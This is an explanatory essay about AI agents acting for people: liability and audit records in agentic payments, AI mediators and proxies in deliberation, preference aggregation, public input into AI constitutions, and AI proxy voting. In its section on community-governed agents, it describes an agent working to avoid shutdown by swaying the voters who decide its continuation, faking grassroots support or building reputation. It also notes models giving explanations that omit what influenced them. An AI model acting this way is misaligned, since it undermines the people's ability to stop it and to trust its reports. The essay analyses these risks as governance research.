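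American Express is extending purchase protection to transactions by AI agents and records the cardholder's intent and spending limits in advance, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. The protection spreads the cost across a large business, but it gives the agent's provider little reason to improve unless American Express can recover the money from that provider.

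The cheapest-avoider rule treats hacking and misunderstanding differently in the bank dispute. Security Boulevard's *See No Evil* (2024) explains that banks bore earlier losses from electronic fraud mostly because they were best placed to prevent them. A bank can notice a login from a strange device or an unusual transfer, so it should bear at least part of the loss when a thief uses a leaked password. It could then recover money from the agent's provider if the provider had stored the password carelessly. But a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer authorised, a problem that PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) raises. The bank can do little about an agent that misreads its user, so the agent's provider should bear those losses.

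### Records that an outsider could check

Who pays for a family's holiday may depend on whether the agent asked for the dates, guessed them or copied them from something the family wrote. If the provider kept a record of each step, an outsider could find out which the agent did.

| Step | What the provider records | What it would settle about the holiday | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The exact wording and any options shown | Whether the agent asked for the dates | Little by itself |
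| Answer | The family's own words | Whether anyone named a weekend | Anything they mentioned in passing, such as an illness |
| Inference | What the agent took the answer to mean, the alternatives and its confidence | Whether it guessed | Guesses about the family, some of them wrong |
| Permission | The mandate or approval, and what the screen showed | Whether the family saw the dates before paying | Budgets and spending limits |
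| Act | What the agent sent, to whom, and the reply | Whether it passed over refundable flights | Purchases and contacts, including other people's details |

The provider should also record which version of the model it used and the instructions it gave the model, so that an investigator can rerun the case. Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards is a poor substitute. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that language models can give plausible explanations that omit what influenced their answers.

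An outsider also needs to know that the provider hasn't edited the record since the dispute began. The provider could give an independent body a hash of each entry, like the hashes in signed mandates. An entry changed later would no longer match its hash, and the body would learn nothing about the family's holiday from the hash.

The record remains a serious privacy risk. A thief or a curious employee could learn from it what the family wants, what it can afford and what worries it. Encrypting the record with a key that the family holds would reduce the risk, and in a dispute the family could release only the entries about the flights. But the provider would then need the family's cooperation to defend itself with the record, so a family that refused to release the relevant entries should lose the presumption that the provider pays.

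Keeping records for less time also protects privacy, but it makes incidents harder to investigate. If half of all incidents take more than 70 days to discover, a provider that deletes its logs after 30 days will often have deleted the relevant ones before it learns of the problem. The retention period could instead depend on the stakes. A provider could delete the details of a soap purchase after a month and keep those of a $5,000 holiday until the family can no longer bring a claim.

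## Deliberation, and what is lost when an AI does it for someone

A complete record can show what Ana's assistant said on her behalf, but not that she heard the other side. Hearing it matters little when a decision affects only her savings, but it matters more when she is part of a group that has to decide together. Suppose her tenants' association is about to vote on a €60,000 lift that would raise everyone's service charge. Ana is busy on the evening of the meeting, so her assistant offers to go in her place.

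The association holds a meeting instead of collecting votes by post so that people can deliberate before they vote. *Deliberative Democracy* (Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues, 2018) defines deliberation as "mutual communication that involves weighing and reflecting on preferences, values and interests" in matters of common concern. On this account, talking before a vote helps people understand the issue, their own interests and one another's. It can also produce agreement, or at least clarify what the vote is about.

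### What deliberation is for

People expect deliberation to inform them, test their reasons, change their minds, produce decisions that the losers can accept, and train them as citizens. Ana's absence affects some of these much more than others.

Ana can inform herself at home, for example by reading that the old lift failed its last inspection. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people who hear evidence on a public question and discuss it. The jurors' attitudes to an Australian environmental issue changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion. Ana therefore doesn't have to be present to become informed, but she does have to pay attention. Her assistant can't do that for her, because if it reads the inspection report and votes, she knows no more than before.

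An agent can do much of the testing of reasons for someone. If Ana opposes the lift because of its cost, a neighbour can tell her agent that repairs would cost more. The agent might even argue her case better than she would. According to *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, people must give their reasons in public and not "merely in the privacy of one's mind", and agents could do this by publishing everything they say. But if the neighbour's reply is a good one, the agent has to guess whether it would persuade Ana. If the agent then switches sides, it changes her vote even though she hasn't changed her mind.

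Whether Ana can accept losing depends partly on how she lost. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* argues that hard choices are easier to accept when a group has considered everyone's claims on their merits instead of giving way to whoever had the most bargaining power. Ana doesn't have to be present for this, since people often accept verdicts in cases that lawyers argued for them. But she would need to know that her agent made her case and how others responded to it.

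Deliberation can train Ana only if she takes part. Green, Kingzette and Neblo, in *Deliberative Democracy and Political Decision-Making*, note that everyday political discussions often fall short of theorists' standards but are associated with higher political participation. This may be because people who are already active talk more about politics. Still, Ana probably wouldn't get better at arguing with her neighbours, or at losing to them, if someone else took her place.

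### Mediators and representatives

An AI can mediate between people who are all taking part in a deliberation, for example by drafting a compromise about the lift for Ana to criticise after she writes down her view. It can also represent someone who is absent, as when it interviews Ana in March and argues about the lift on her behalf in May without telling her. Evidence that mediators work well is weak evidence that representatives do, because people using a mediator still do the thinking themselves.

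### The Habermas Machine

The main experiment with an AI mediator comes from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system on 5,734 people in the UK. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works as follows:

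1. About five people each write a short opinion, with reasons, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They don't see or speak to one another.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the best ones.
4. The participants rank these statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
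5. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and the participants vote again.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers had one participant in each of 75 groups act as mediator, with some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a good professional.

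Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the two sides, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60 points. After mediation, agreement rose by about 8 points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In 75 other groups, people only read and rated one another's opinions, and agreement didn't change. Something about the mediation therefore caused the increase, but it may not have been the AI, because views also converged when a human mediator's statement won. This suggests that a shared draft matters more than who writes it.

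The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had exactly that weight in the first statements. The weight rose to 36% after the criticisms.

The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Over three one-hour sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the machine can't check facts, so a group that starts out misinformed may agree on a mistake.

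Critics have mostly questioned the aim of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said people should structure a discussion to reach consensus. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, suggesting that people may endorse a statement because it fairly records what they still disagree about.

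Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, makes a more precise criticism. People can approve of a statement because they have reasoned their way to common ground, or because the machine found wording that nobody minded, and approval ratings can't tell these apart. Flechtner proposes using the Deliberative Reason Index, which researchers developed for human assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "safety matters more than cost", and rank the possible policies. The index is

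DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |rC − rP| over all pairs of people),

where rC is how closely two people's ratings of the considerations correlate, and rP is the same for their rankings of the policies. If two tenants have correlations of 0.6 and 0.5, they score 0.8. If they share the same concerns (0.6) but their rankings of the policies are unrelated (0), they score −0.2, which suggests that at least one of them hasn't connected reasons to conclusions. Two people who disagree about everything can still score highly, so the index doesn't reward bland compromise. Nobody has yet reported it for the Habermas Machine.

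Later work from Google DeepMind gives more reason not to rely on approval. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied 879 people who divided real donations among charities, in groups of three with five minutes to chat. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they moved some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mainly because it seemed more inclusive, yet their contributions were no more equal than without one. This shows that people can like a process that influences their decisions. It doesn't contradict the earlier study, because these facilitators joined a live chat instead of drafting statements.

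The machine's makers have been fairly cautious. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe how it might serve 1,000 residents. The system would find common ground within each of 100 virtual tables of ten people, then across groups of ten tables, then across all the groups, and residents could inspect the statements at every level. But they accept that people who never meet may not build trust or empathy, and that some may misstate their opinions to shift the result. They also don't know whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

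### From augmented democracy to AI proxies

The idea of giving each citizen a software representative is older than the technology needed to build one. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) traces proposals for software that acts politically for people back to 2005. The best-known is César Hidalgo's augmented democracy, which Low and Duys date to 2018. Hidalgo proposed giving each citizen a digital twin that would take part in politics for them.

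Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders extended the idea in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an extract from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. In the most modest version, the proxy advises a voter on ballot questions and asks for guidance when it isn't sure of her position. In the most radical version, millions of proxies form a legislature, where they debate and vote on laws and consult their owners on the issues those owners care about most. Schneier and Sanders expect this to help people whom elections serve badly, such as minorities scattered across many districts.

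Schneier and Sanders also give one of the clearest objections to their own proposal. People form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, rather than already having them for an AI to find. If the proxies do the debating and report the result, citizens may lose the ability to debate. They suggest that people might let AI help them deliberate and build consensus, "but nothing more". That limit would allow the Habermas Machine but rule out the legislature of proxies.

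### Habermolt in use

Habermolt, the platform Low and Duys built, is a small working version of the idea. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 deliberations among 159 agents.

An agent interviews its user and keeps what it learns in a text file that serves as its memory. On a schedule the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it has enough information about the user. It writes a short opinion in the user's name, may propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks all the statements so that the platform can pick a winner. A weekly email points the user to the action that another model rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

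The agents read one another's opinions but don't argue back and forth, so even the testing of reasons is limited. A user can ask for an interview on a topic before her agent joins, which gives her a chance to think about it. But the agents draw most of their opinions from memory, without the user's involvement.

Low and colleagues used cosine similarity, on which identical texts score 1, to measure how alike the opinions of each kind were. Opinions written without the user averaged 0.745, and those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, probably on a wider range of models, were just as alike, at 0.747. Longer memories didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive either.

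The comparison includes only 33 interview-based opinions, and people who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views. But the result fits the evidence that digital twins miss much of how people differ from one another. A deliberation among such agents could look like broad agreement when the agreement comes mostly from the agents sharing one kind of model.

Users could have corrected this, but only 8 of the 91 who submitted an opinion through a Habermolt-hosted agent ever revised one. The low stakes may explain much of this, though some of the other 83 may have been satisfied. When someone does revise an opinion, the platform can't distinguish a correction of the agent's mistake from a change of mind. Low and colleagues therefore leave open whether delegated deliberation can change the people it represents.

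In Flechtner's 1,320 runs, groups of five AI agents discussed topics from 12 real citizens' assemblies. The agents were about as respectful and as good at giving reasons as people, scoring 2.94 out of 4 to people's 2.98. But their views at the start were only about a third as varied as people's. Their score on the Deliberative Reason Index rose by about 0.03, compared with 0.10 for people, and the margin of error for the agents' gain included zero.

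In a smaller trial of 60 runs, Flechtner gave the agents profiles based on the views of real assembly members. These agents started out more varied than people but still didn't improve on the index. People in the assemblies had mostly moved closer together on which policies they preferred, whereas the agents moved closer together on the considerations and kept their preferences, as if adjusting their reasons to suit their conclusions. None of these agents had interviewed anyone, and the models date from late 2025, so newer agents with better information might do better. For now, a courteous, well-argued transcript is poor evidence that anyone's reasons were tested.

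### Speaking for oneself, or through an agent

Anthis and colleagues compared being represented by an agent with speaking for oneself. They asked 746 Americans to divide a budget among four priorities on a topic in AI safety. On privacy, for example, one priority was limiting government surveillance. Each person tried three processes in random order:

- In direct discussion, the person debated the budget with four AI agents playing invented people, and another AI wrote up the result.
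- With "pluralistic agents", an AI interviewed the person and then spoke for them in a similar debate.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the person, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget alone.

Participants rated direct discussion at 7.6 out of 10 for satisfaction, their own agents at 6.9 and the single AI at 6.1. The agents therefore closed about half the gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and on a longer questionnaire they closed 68% of it. Participants rated direct discussion and the agents about equally fair, but one complained that the agent "was steamrolled", and another found it difficult to keep up with the bots in the direct discussion.

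People's own budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after their agents had debated for them. This is tentatively good news for representatives, since most of the change in views seems to survive delegation, but there are three reasons to be careful. Some of the movement is probably noise, because people's answers vary from one asking to the next even when nothing has happened. The study also didn't test whether anyone had learned anything, so the movement may not be improvement. Finally, participants rated the process several times while it was running, so they were following it to some extent, whereas a Habermolt user whose agent joins a debate overnight may never see it.

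The comparison also leaves out other people, because everyone else in the direct discussion was an AI. The study compares talking to AIs directly with sending an AI agent to do it, so it can't show what Ana would lose by missing a meeting with her neighbours. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to imagine a discussion with other humans, the participants split evenly on whether they would prefer that or an agent.

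In another part of the study, Anthis and colleagues looked at which agents get their way. They ran 5,947 debates in which agents represented invented people, and measured influence by how close the final budget came to what each person wanted. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets. If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 30, 30, 20 and 20, the differences add up to 20 and the score is 90.

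Agents instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative gained influence. Speaking later and naming exact figures also helped, and plain figures helped more than exaggerated ones. Among the underlying models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

None of these advantages depends on how good a person's reasons are. In a tenants' meeting, they would favour whoever had the better model or knew to tell it to be stubborn. The organiser could remove some of them by giving every agent the same model and word limit and by shuffling the speaking order. Stubbornness is harder to regulate, because an agent that gives way too easily represents its user poorly. In the part of the study with real people, participants with less cooperative agents were keener on being represented, so users may well choose the behaviour that makes the discussion worse.

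### Does an absent person deliberate?

*Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) quotes the political theorist Bernard Manin, who argued that legitimacy comes from the process by which people form their will, not from a will they already had. If he is right, an agent that carries Ana's existing opinion of the lift into a meeting skips that process, because Ana herself hasn't deliberated, even if the agents exchanged excellent arguments.

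This conclusion is weaker if deliberation can happen in a person's head. In *Reflective Democracy*, Goodin proposes that people who can't all meet should imagine what others would say about a proposal. Ana's assistant could help by sending her the best argument against her view, perhaps from a neighbour on the fifth floor who uses a wheelchair. If Ana thinks it over, she has done some deliberating, though nobody can reply to her. But she has to read the message, and Habermolt's users seldom acted on the messages they received.

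Low and Duys instead reply that most people now take no part at all. A citizens' assembly has room for a few dozen people, and tenants often learn of a decision after a committee has made it. Low and Duys say they want agents for cases where including more people would have cost too much, not to replace the people who already take part. Most citizens' absence is also normal in a democracy, where members of parliament do the deliberating.

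The reply is a good argument for collecting more views. Suppose Ana's building has 200 flats and 15 people come to meetings, mostly from the lower floors. Agents for the other 185 households might report that 40 of them include someone who struggles with stairs, which the 15 ought to know before they decide. But a good survey would do the same, and the 185 households still wouldn't have deliberated. The comparison with parliament is also weaker than it looks. A member who changes position during a debate can explain the change to voters, who can vote her out if they aren't convinced. Ana can edit her agent, but only if she notices what it did.

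The effect of the agents depends on how the association uses them. If they supply evidence to a meeting of people, they add to the discussion and take little away from it. If they vote, 185 households that never heard the discussion can outvote the 15 that did. Postal ballots allow the same thing, but they are not usually described as deliberation. An organiser who uses agents should report how many people took part themselves, how many read what their agent had said, and how many changed it.

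The reply also assumes that agents would reach only people who would otherwise stay away. Some of the 15 might start sending agents too, or the committee might stop booking the hall. The people who still came could find the discussion changed. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents joined groups as ordinary members, and the groups could end up agreeing on expressions that were more abstract and less based in human experience. A good tool might instead bring people back. *Agora* (2026) uses AI to teach consensus-finding by letting users change a policy and see how support shifts among people who gave real interviews.

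Existing studies can't settle which of these would happen. They measure satisfaction, similarity and short-term changes of view, mostly among volunteers with nothing at stake. *DeliberationBench* (2026) comes a little closer to a proper comparison, because its participants talk with a chatbot about the same proposals that people debated in earlier deliberative polls. But they speak for themselves, so it doesn't test AI representatives.

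A better test would use a real decision, such as the lift. Researchers could randomly assign tenants to four groups: one invited to the meeting, one given an agent and a summary of what it heard, one given an agent but no summary, and one given only a postal vote. Afterwards, they could check what each group knew about the lift and whether those on the losing side accepted the result. A year later, they could count how many people from each group came to the next meeting.

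## Acting on the wishes of many people

In 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a thought experiment in which an AI talks to everyone about their values for a couple of hours. The AI then works out what would serve the public best, given that it "can't make everybody happy all the time". Confino (2024), in *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to ‘love humanity’*, presents this as a way to find out which principles AI should follow.

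Interviews on a very large scale are becoming feasible. The political theorist Hélène Landemore notes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week of 2025. But interviews don't settle whom to ask, what to ask them, how to combine their answers, or who may act on the result. In Altman's sketch, the AI makes the last two decisions. Combining answers is hard even when the group has three members and the system understands each of them perfectly.

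### Three neighbours and a lift

Suppose Ana's tenants' association asks a committee of three, Carla, Dev and Emil, to decide whether to buy the €60,000 lift. The three agree that the association should buy it only if the building needs a new lift and the tenants can afford one. An assistant interviews them and gets these answers.

| | Does the building need it? | Can the tenants afford it? | Should the association buy it? |
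|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dev | Yes | No | No |
| Emil | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A majority of the committee accepts each reason for buying the lift, but a majority also rejects buying it. The assistant would therefore order the lift if it acted on the members' reasons, but not if it acted on their conclusions. Altman's AI would ask about values, which are closer to reasons than to conclusions, so it could do something that most of the people it interviewed would vote against.

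Acting on reasons lets the association explain its decision to the tenants: the building needs a lift, and they can afford one. A committee that accepted both statements and still refused would look confused. But two of the three members don't want the lift and will have to help pay for it. Combining reasons can also reward lying. If Dev falsely tells the assistant that the building doesn't need a new lift, only Carla still says it does, so the assistant drops the purchase, as Dev wanted.

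The assistant would do better to ask for both reasons and conclusions, since it can't discover a conflict between them if it asks for only one. It would also do better to hand the question back to the committee when they conflict, because Emil may not have read the report on the old lift's failed inspection and might change his mind once Carla shows it to him.

Another difficulty appears when the committee has three options: buy a new lift, repair the old one, or close it and save the money. Suppose the members rank them like this:

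- Carla: buy, repair, close
- Dev: repair, close, buy
- Emil: close, buy, repair

Carla and Emil prefer buying to repairing. Carla and Dev prefer repairing to closing. Dev and Emil prefer closing to buying. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, so whichever option the association chooses, two of the three people would prefer another.

Buying beats repairing, repairing beats closing, and closing beats buying. If the assistant compares two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option left out of the first comparison always wins. For example, if it starts with buying against repairing, buying wins and then loses to closing. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the outcome, and in an AI system the order may be set by a line of code that no tenant has read.

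Any rule that treats all the members and all the options alike must produce a tie here, because each option is one member's first choice, another's second and another's third. Something else has to break the tie, such as a chair's casting vote or a coin toss, and the tenants should know which before anyone answers a question.

### Asking the public, then making the rules

Some organisations have already asked groups of people what they want and built the answers into a system. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) did this with 412 Food Rescue, an American charity that collects surplus food. The charity has to choose a recipient for each donation, which can mean weighing a short drive against greater need. About two dozen employees, donors, volunteers and recipients each helped to build a model of their own views, and the models then voted on where food should go. A participant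 could spend a few hours answering questions and have their model vote on every later donation.

The system only recommended recipients, and the charity made the final decision. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and *WeBuildAI* reports that the process improved procedural fairness and the distribution of food. The participants' confidence does not establish that the models were accurate, since Fell's participants also trusted agents that often got them wrong. A model built on one day also keeps the answers people gave that day, even though their moral choices vary when they are asked again.

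*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* argues more broadly that collecting individual preferences can hold back social justice, using software that assigns pupils to schools as its example. A family can rank the schools on a list, but the ranking doesn't show that the family thinks they are all underfunded. Letting people challenge the options as well as rank them would fix this, but it would make their answers harder to combine.

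Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to vote on possible principles. Participants could add their own after voting on 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They were broadly representative in age, gender, income and region, but the researchers had screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI.

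The researchers made several choices that affected the result. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion and removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as that the AI should report crimes. That left 275 statements. Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

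score = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B).

If 95% of one group and half of the other agreed, the score would be only 0.475. The researchers took statements from the highest score down until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would just have missed it.

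*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this, because either group can block a statement that the other strongly supports. But it protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. Suppose wheelchair users make up 10% of each group and all reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The statement still scores 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and goes into the constitution.

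Anthropic trained a research model on the public's principles. The model showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on the company's own constitution, and did equally well in language and mathematics. This is good evidence that public input needn't make a model worse, but it had much less effect on Anthropic's products. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one of the public's principles to train a model that it released. The company kept the power to decide what to do with the rest. Landemore writes that a small internal team, with some outside experts and input from Claude, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026.

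OpenAI asked people about examples instead of principles. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English each ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their rankings. An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time and differed most on political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI concedes that the ranking model had earlier training on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec.

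Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and an internal review adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI had a fair reason not to follow the rankings automatically. Someone judging a single political message has no reason to think about what happens if a campaign requests a million of them. But the company never asked the participants about its final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would recognise the new rules as theirs. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

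### Voting by proxy

Organisations with thousands of members or investors have a more basic problem, which is that hardly anyone votes. Only 2% of eligible investors opted in to Vanguard's pilot of voting choice, according to Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, although most of those in Vanguard's own research wanted a say. Fulay and colleagues propose giving each investor an AI representative that learns their views through questions and estimates how likely they are to support each shareholder proposal. The fund would weight each estimate by the money invested and add them up:

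support = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₙpₙ,

where v is an investor's share of the fund and p is the estimated probability that they would vote yes.

The fund still has to decide how to turn the total into votes. Suppose every investor has a 60% chance of supporting a climate proposal. If the fund splits its votes in proportion, 60% of them are yes. If it first rounds each investor's probability to a yes or a no, or votes all its shares with the majority, 100% are yes. This choice could decide a close vote, so investors should know which method applies before they start teaching a representative.

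Fulay and colleagues call such representatives "incorruptible", which is hard to accept given how easily Andy Hall misled his AI delegate. If a fund owned 8% of a company and used one model to represent all its investors, one well-chosen sentence might change how the fund votes most of that 8%. Fulay and colleagues do acknowledge other risks, including that the representatives may predict some groups less accurately and that investors may stop paying attention. They see AI representatives as a possible complement to investor assemblies, in which about 150 randomly chosen investors would discuss the trade-offs and write guidelines for the fund's managers.

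In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management business dropped the advisory firms ISS and Glass Lewis for American votes and replaced them with an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ. The platform analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers, according to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026). ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* puts the money behind those votes at over $4.5 trillion, while Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, puts it at more than $7 trillion.

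Proxy IQ may well make the managers better informed, but analysing companies is different from finding out what clients want. If two clients disagree about the climate, the manager can't use better data about an oil company to decide which of them to follow. The manager is still a trustee, but now uses an AI instead of outside advisers.

In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a system closer to Fulay and colleagues' idea. It is meant for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are online groups whose members vote on how to run them. *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes personal AI models that would learn each member's values and vote on thousands of decisions. Cryptography would hide how each member voted, to prevent bribery and coercion.

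Secret ballots make it harder to buy votes, but also harder to catch an AI steward that votes wrongly. Each member would need a private way to check their own steward's votes, and few may use it. *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a rival project's reply, argues that people should vote themselves and AI should have read-only access. That would keep the choice with the members, but the project's design expects each participant to make seven decisions a day, which seems unrealistic for organisations that already struggle to get people to vote.

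### When an agent can sway its voters

If people vote on whether an agent may keep operating, the agent has a reason to influence them. This problem arises in *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026), a proposal for agents that serve a whole community, such as one that allocates electricity on a city's grid.

Under their proposal, residents would receive a special currency and spend it to support or oppose letting the agent run for another period. Each side's score is

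S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²,

where each c is one person's contribution. The square roots favour many small contributions over one large one. Five supporters who spend 4 each score (5 × 2)², or 100, while one objector who spends 36 scores only 36. The supporters win even though they spent less in total. If their lead is large enough, the agent receives a budget of computing power, up to a safety limit that no vote can raise. A chip enforces the budget, so the agent stops when it runs out.

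The agent has no currency to spend, but it can talk to the people who have some. Suppose five supporters spend 4 each and four objectors spend 9 each. The objectors win by 144 to 100, and the agent has to stop. If it persuades one objector to switch sides, the supporters win by 169 to 81. The agent might not need to persuade anyone, because the supporters also win, by 100 to 81, if one objector loses interest and spends nothing.

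Chandra and colleagues list other ways an agent could influence a vote, such as faking grassroots support or behaving well to build up a reputation beforehand. A simple ban on influence wouldn't work, because an agent that wins support by providing reliable service at low cost is doing what voters should reward. The researchers call a voting system robust if manipulation up to a given size can never change its decision. They haven't found such a system, and they describe this as the central open problem.

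They do offer partial protections. Compensation would depend on verified harm instead of popular feeling, the people who run the agent would not also govern it, and a vote to stop it would lead to a pause and a review. Verifying harm requires an auditor or something like a court, because a chip can record how much computing an agent used but not whether it hurt anyone. It would also be sensible to keep the agent from interviewing the people who vote on it. If tenants are deciding whether to keep their building's assistant, someone other than the assistant should write and ask the questions.

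### Real people and simulated ones

Altman would ask everyone, but an AI company can most easily ask its own users. Landemore proposes starting with users because the companies can reach so many people. ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. A random sample of 1,000 people would be a better guide to public opinion, because it usually estimates support for a policy to within about three percentage points. An estimate from a billion volunteers could be off by much more, because people who dislike AI or have no internet access would be missing.

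Landemore accepts that such a consultation would have limited legitimacy and treats it as the first of three stages. This stage could produce a draft statement of what people want from AI within months. People would then discuss the draft online, with AI facilitators. Finally, citizens' assemblies around the world would feed into a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the draft. Citizens' assemblies usually choose members by lottery, which helps include people who would never volunteer. However, those who decline the invitation may differ from those who accept.

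Landemore defends an imperfect first draft by pointing out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion. But the correction often took more than a century, so the comparison better supports fixing the date of the later assemblies in advance than trusting the first draft.

A cheaper option is to have AI models simulate the public instead of asking people. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this with 640 simulated Koreans and eight questions from national surveys. The main model's answers differed from those of real demographic groups by an average of 29 percentage points. Of 110 differences between groups, the model got the direction right in 49 and reversed it in 51. Two real people of the same sex, age, education and region chose the same pair of answers 4%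 to 8% of the time, but two simulated people did so 46% to 47% of the time.

Letting the simulated citizens debate didn't fix this. Between 35% and 50% of them changed sides during debates, but in five of the six models tested, the groups ended up in nearly the same place when each simulated citizen argued alone without seeing anyone else's contribution. Agents built from the records of 498 real people also failed to reproduce opinions in a 2017 Korean deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues think simulations may be useful for finding arguments that a real discussion should consider, which is much safer than counting the simulated citizens' votes.

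More accurate simulations would create other dangers. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, point out that a good model of how immigrants behave could help a government to design better services or to deport people more efficiently. They propose three conditions:

- Policymakers shouldn't treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings.
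- The people simulated should help to choose the scenarios, check the model against their experience, and have a formal chance to contest how officials interpret the results.
- The official record should name who made each important choice, and whoever commissions a simulation shouldn't control the check on its accuracy.

These conditions would remove much of the savings that make simulations attractive. *Cognitive Digital Twins* warns that institutions may prefer simulations because real participation is slower, more expensive and more likely to meet resistance. Luo and colleagues hope that voluntary guidelines will work while few people build such simulations. But a government looking for ways to deport people is unlikely to follow them voluntarily, so the law would have to require the second condition. That condition matters because simulated people can't correct the system, as Low and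 colleagues note.

### Publishing and testing the rule

Organisers should publish the questions, the weights and the method of combining answers before anyone takes part. The tenants could then see which comparison comes first, and investors could see whether the fund rounds their representatives' estimates. Huang and colleagues released their anonymised data and the code that produced the constitution, so anyone can check which principles a different cut-off would have included. Publishing individual answers could identify people in small groups, so an independent auditor may have to check those answers instead.

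Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, offers some tests for this method. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI system as a rule that turns people's stated preferences into an outcome. One test, anonymity, requires the system to treat everyone's preferences alike. This isn't always desirable, since a tenant on the fifth floor has more at stake in a decision about the lift than one on the ground floor. A system that ignored everyone's preferences would also pass the test.

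The participation test requires that nobody gets a worse result by stating their preferences than by staying silent. Under unanimity, the system must not choose repairs if everyone prefers a new lift and one is possible. Pareto efficiency also rules out repairs if at least one person prefers the new lift and nobody prefers repairs. None of these tests would stop the system from always siding with the same majority, so Bachmann and colleagues also consider fairness over time, under which a group with 10% of the members should be able to influence at least 10% of the decisions.

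AI systems are too unpredictable to pass such tests every time, but an auditor can count how often they fail. The auditor could also compare the system's decision with the one it would have made without any answers. If everyone prefers the decision made without answers, asking them has made things worse. These tests can't detect a leading question or a missing option, so publishing the questions also matters.

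### Who may refuse

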